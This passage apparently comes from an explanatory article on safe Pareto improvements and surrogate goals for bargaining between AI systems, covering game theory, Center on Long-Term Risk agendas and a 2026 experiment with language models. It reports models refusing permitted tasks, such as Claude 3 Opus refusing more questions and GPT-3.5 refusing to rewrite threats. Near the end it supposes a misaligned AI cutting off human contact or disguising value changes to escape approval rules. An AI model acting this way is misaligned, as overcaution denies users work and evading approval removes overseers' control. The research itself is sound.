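If each commission makes the demand a quarter of the time, which is the game's symmetric equilibrium, they clash one time in 16. The agreement then raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. It helps more if they clash more often and makes no difference if they never clash, so the parliaments can accept it without knowing how often clashes will happen.

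### The formal definition

Call the original game Γ and the game under the new instructions Γˢ. Π(Γ) is the outcome when the representatives (here, the commissions) play Γ, and *uᵢ* is what an outcome is worth to original player *i* (here, a country). Γˢ is a safe Pareto improvement on Γ if, with certainty and for every player,

*uᵢ*(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ *uᵢ*(Π(Γ)).

Oesterheld and Conitzer need two assumptions to prove that the desert agreement qualifies. The first is that representatives never choose an action if another would be better whatever the rival does, and that deleting these worse actions doesn't affect how they play.

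The second is that representatives play equivalent games in equivalent ways. Once such actions are removed, two games are equivalent if they differ only in the names of the actions and in the scale and zero point of each player's payoffs. In symbols, matching outcomes satisfy *uᵢ* = *λᵢuᵢ*′ + *cᵢ*, where *λᵢ* is positive.

This assumption is much weaker than a forecast of how the representatives will bargain, but it could still be false. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that names and context can matter, since people often choose an option because it stands out. A commission might also struggle to treat a quarrel between two leaders as seriously as a war.

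### Replacing a war without changing the demands

The same method could help the two AIs in the earlier commitment race, where each can lock in a demand for 60 out of 100 or ask for only 40. War leaves each with 20. Suppose they agree in advance to replace war with a mild contest that leaves each with 35, and to have their negotiators bargain as if the contest left each with 20.

| Demands | Payoffs without the agreement | Payoffs with it | What the negotiators count |
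|---|---|---|---|
| Both ask for 40 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| One locks in 60, the other asks for 40 | 60, 40 | 60, 40 | 60, 40 |
| Both lock in 60 | 20, 20 | 35, 35 | 20, 20 |

The agreement doesn't change either side's bargaining position, because the negotiators fear a breakdown as much as before and so lock in 60 in the same cases. In the equilibrium described earlier, both lock in 60 in 11 per cent of cases, and the agreement raises each AI's average payoff from 46.7 to 48.3.

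The benefit disappears if the negotiators count the contest at its true value of 35. As the earlier calculation showed, clashes then become four times as common and the average falls to 43.3. A war leaves each AI 30 worse off than an even split would, and a contest leaves each 15 worse off, so the agreement does harm on average if it makes clashes more than twice as common.

One party can also spoil the agreement alone. Suppose B thinks A is 50 per cent likely to lock in 60. If B treats a breakdown as worth 20, it expects 45 from asking for 40 and only 40 from locking in 60, so it asks for 40. If it treats a breakdown as worth 35, it expects 47.5 from locking in 60, so it does that instead. A then gets 40 instead of 50 if it asked for 40, and 35 instead of 60 if it locked in 60, so in either case it would have done better to refuse the agreement.

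A cautious AI will therefore join only if joining doesn't lead its rival to demand more. The Center on Long-Term Risk is considering two versions of this condition. Under participation independence, the rival demands what it would have demanded if the first AI hadn't joined. Under foreknowledge independence, it demands what it would have demanded if it had known beforehand that the first AI wouldn't join.

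An AI could meet the first condition but not the second. It might demand 60 from everyone, whether or not they join, because it expects them to join. It would have demanded 50 if it had known they wouldn't. Anyone who stays out then faces a higher demand backed by the threat of a real war. The Center hasn't settled whether the second, stricter condition is necessary.

### Shrinking the stakes for real

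Sauerberg and Oesterheld study agreements in which the parties commit to act on the result of a symbolic game and then announce their moves in it. The parties arrange the real payoffs so that this game has the same structure as the original one. These agreements don't require anyone to treat a harmless outcome as a harmful one.

Their example is a version of Chicken in which a crash gives each driver −9 and swerving together gives each 3. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. The second driver also has a move that nobody would normally choose, which gives the first driver 8 and the second 0. The drivers can use this move, along with payments and lotteries, to turn every ordinary payoff *v* into 0.5*v* + 2.5. The crash then gives each driver −2, and no other outcome gets worse. Every gap between payoffs is halved, so the drivers' incentives keep the same proportions.

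The two AIs can't do this with their own resources. The 60–40 and 40–60 splits use up all 100, so improving either split for one AI makes it worse for the other. Each AI's payoffs of 60 and 40 therefore have to stay fixed, and a rescaling that leaves two values fixed leaves every value fixed, including the 20 from war.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that an outsider can remove this obstacle by buying a contract whose value depends on the result of the symbolic game. A safe Pareto improvement then exists in almost any game where the players' total payoff can vary. But two AI systems fighting over most of the world's resources might not find an outsider rich enough to take the other side of the contract.

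### When each party has its own reason to join

A change that benefits everyone is of little use if each party would rather not take part. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) study parties that submit programs able to read each other's code. Each party chooses its program based on beliefs about the other party that may be wrong, so the programs can still make incompatible demands.

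Each program in this scheme first works out what would happen under both parties' original demands. If the result is inefficient, each program announces a set of outcomes that it would accept and that leave neither party worse off. This set can depend on the other program's code. If the two sets overlap, a shared rule picks one of the best outcomes in the overlap. Otherwise, the original demands stand.

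The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of two agents bargaining over the values of a successor AI. One demands a 50 per cent share. The other demands 80 per cent and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. If both can renegotiate, they might instead agree that each will try to take control without using the device. The conflict would continue but be far less destructive.

Under the theorem's assumptions, each party has no reason to avoid programs that guarantee it the larger of two payoffs:

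- what it would get from the original demands;
- the lowest payoff it receives in any efficient outcome, which the paper calls its Pareto meet minimum.

If the only efficient outcomes for the two AIs are the even split and the two 60–40 splits, the lowest efficient payoff is 40, so a clash would leave each with at least 40 instead of the 20 it gets from war. But if one AI could also receive all 100, the lowest efficient payoff would be 0, and the guarantee would not improve on 20.

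The theorem is therefore most useful when war would be worse than total surrender, for instance because it would destroy things both sides already had. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that no higher minimum can be guaranteed in general, because the parties may hold beliefs that leave them with no more than this one.

The theorem assumes that a party doesn't expect its rival to punish it for being willing to renegotiate. Without this assumption, a fallback can leave both parties worse off. Suppose each AI always offers a fallback worth 40 to both. Demanding 60 then carries no risk, because it brings 60 or 40, depending on what the rival demands, whereas asking for 40 brings 50 or 40. Both AIs therefore always demand 60 and end up with 40 each, less than the 46.7 they averaged with no fallback.

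The Center acknowledges that the 2024 algorithm is vulnerable to this kind of exploitation. It proposes offering the fallback only to rivals that don't bargain harder against parties willing to renegotiate, but has not yet confirmed formally that this works. Even with this change, a rival might set its demands using cruder information, such as whether the other party uses safe Pareto improvements at all. The theorem also assumes that the parties commit simultaneously, know each other's payoffs and can read each other's code exactly.

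### How a surrogate goal redirects a threat

A surrogate goal applies the same idea to threats, and a target can adopt one without the threatener's agreement. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the name in a 2017 blog post.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, give the example of Bob, who leaves some business decisions to an AI agent. Alice threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking the business unless the agent withdraws from the local market. A surrogate goal would work as follows:

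1. Bob picks an action that is harmless to him but would cost Alice just as much, such as burning $100 of her own money.
2. He builds his agent to care about preventing this as much as it cares about preventing the adverts.
3. Alice can now threaten to burn the money, with the same chance of success as before.
4. If the agent refuses and Alice carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

In the earlier extortion example, the extortionist demands 20, threatens a harm of 50 and spends 5 to inflict it. With 70 per cent of targets refusing, the averages per threat are:

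| | Ordinary threat | Surrogate threat |
|---|---|---|
| Extortionist's gain | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Target's loss | 41 | 6 |
| Loss to both together | 38.5 | 3.5 |

The target still pays as often as before, so a surrogate goal doesn't stop extortion. It removes the harm from threats that fail.

So far, the extortionist has no reason to prefer the surrogate threat. The target can give it one by caring slightly more about the surrogate, so that the extortionist can make an equally effective threat that it would lose less by carrying out. If it lost 4.5 instead of 5 when carrying out the surrogate threat, its gain per threat would rise from 2.5 to 2.85. The target could instead become less willing to give in to ordinary threats, but this might backfire against an extortionist who hasn't noticed the surrogate goal.

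The target also has to respond to surrogate threats as it would have to ordinary ones. If it refused 75 per cent of them instead of 70, the extortionist's gain would fall to 1.25, and it would gain more from ordinary threats. If the target gave in more often, it would lose more money.

Bob might want to tell his agent to refuse more often, since refusing no longer hurts him. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore thinks surrogate goals may work only if the agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments, so that the agent deciding how to respond to threats genuinely cares about the surrogate.

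### Why a threatener might not switch

A threatener has to believe that the target really cares about the surrogate. If the extortionist thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the goal is fake and the target will refuse every surrogate threat, it expects payment 27 per cent of the time instead of 30, and its expected gain falls to 1.75. To make the surrogate threat as attractive as an ordinary one, the target would have to respond even when carrying out the threat would reduce the extortionist's payoff by less than about 4.

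If the extortionist thought a fake was 50 per cent likely, the surrogate threat would have to reduce its payoff by less than 0.6. Threats with so small a downside could attract people who would never have made an ordinary one.

Outsiders may find it hard to check what an AI cares about. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) instead considers promises whose breach the other side can detect afterwards. A promise to disarm is easier to check this way than a change in an agent's preferences.

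Some threateners would refuse to switch to threatening the surrogate even if they believed the target, because they gain from the harm itself, like the spiteful agents and data thieves described earlier. Others may suspect that the target will give in less often once threats are harmless, and so commit in advance to ignoring any surrogate. If the target has already committed to giving in less often because it expected the threatener to switch, the two commitments are incompatible and the threatener does real harm.

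Oesterheld has also pointed out a gap in the argument for surrogate goals. Showing that a surrogate goal is better than the default doesn't show that it is better than every other policy. If Bob can prove what his agent cares about, he can perhaps also prove that it will never give in. A surrogate goal, however, limits the harm from threats that are already binding, which refusal can't do. It also leaves the threatener no worse off, so the threatener has less reason to try to defeat it.

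### Surrogate goals in language models

A surrogate goal might also affect an agent's behaviour when nobody is threatening it. For example, Bob's agent could waste his money campaigning against artists who burn banknotes. Oesterheld and colleagues tested for such side effects in what appears to be the first experimental study of surrogate goals.

They wrote 101 scenarios, each with three versions of a threat. The threatener would harm the user in the first, burn its own money in the second, and do something pointless in the third, such as spend money on baking pineapple pizzas. A successful method would make the model give in to the money-burning threat exactly as often as it had originally given in to the threat of harm, without making it more responsive to the pointless one.

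The simplest method was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one. Another was to fine-tune the model on examples of the desired responses. In a third method, the model first decided whether a message contained a surrogate threat, then rewrote any such threat as the equivalent ordinary one, and finally responded to the rewritten version in a fresh conversation. There, the model couldn't see that the original threat was harmless, so it had no reason to take the threat less seriously.

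Fine-tuning matched the original responses best, the three-step method did almost as well, and the simple prompt did much worse. The three-step method had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 situations where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the model's decisions by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning. The simple prompt changed them by slightly more than 5 points if the model could reason first and by more than 10 if it couldn't. The simple prompt also made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on standard tests, apparently because the model refused more questions.

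These models are very old, and newer ones might manage with a simple prompt. GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that the three-step method produced answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The researchers also had to adjust their prompts because some models never gave in to any threat, while others gave in to pointless threats as often as to ordinary ones.

The study shows that a developer can make a model treat two kinds of threat alike, at least when the model can only accept or refuse. No agent played Alice, so the study doesn't show whether a threatener would switch from one kind to the other. She would have to check that Bob was still using the three-step method, which he could secretly remove. Real targets can also do more than accept or refuse. Bob could answer the adverts with adverts of his own, but it's unclear what the equivalent response to burning money would be.

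### The 2026 agenda and the risk of committing too early

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default. Its April 2026 agenda is about the chance that an early decision by people or AI systems will make these improvements impossible or unattractive.

For example, developers might forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach any humans, and thinks this would add very little risk of misalignment. That seems optimistic, since a misaligned AI could describe some other change to its values as a surrogate goal, or cut off contact with people to use the exception.

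A hasty commitment could also leave rivals with no reason to cooperate. If an AI has already committed to an inflated demand because it expects any conflict to be mild, a rival may refuse to make conflict milder.

The Center plans to test whether current models:

- endorse commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements, or fail to suggest such improvements where they would clearly help;
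- misunderstand the concept, or make plain mistakes in reasoning about it;
- express too much confidence about questions that experts dispute;
- make high-stakes commitments without looking into alternatives when they have the time and tools to do so.

The tests would start with ordinary chats and move on to negotiations between agents. The Center wants to share the resulting datasets with AI companies' safety teams and find out whether simple measures, such as giving models reading material on the subject, help. It concedes that clear failures may be rare and that results from current models may not apply to later ones. Training models to be wary of commitments could also backfire by delaying commitments that would make conflict less destructive.

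Other parts of the agenda cover the theory, an argument that AI companies should keep these options open, and ways to hand some of the research to AI assistants. The Center found in April that models were mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given a lot of background material.

Progress has been slow. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) mentions a brief report on its first tests and a benchmark still in development, and says very limited staff capacity is holding the work back. The center ran a four-week online course in August, partly to find people to hire. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how to continue the tests and invites collaborators.

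A later post from the Center on Long-Term Risk examines why an agent might still opt out of a safe Pareto improvement, for instance to signal that it is aggressive. The Center has also published plans for 2027, which it may revise after hearing from experts. A commenter on the Center's agenda asked for a list of concrete scenarios in which these agreements should help. Such a list would make it easier to judge how much damage they could prevent.
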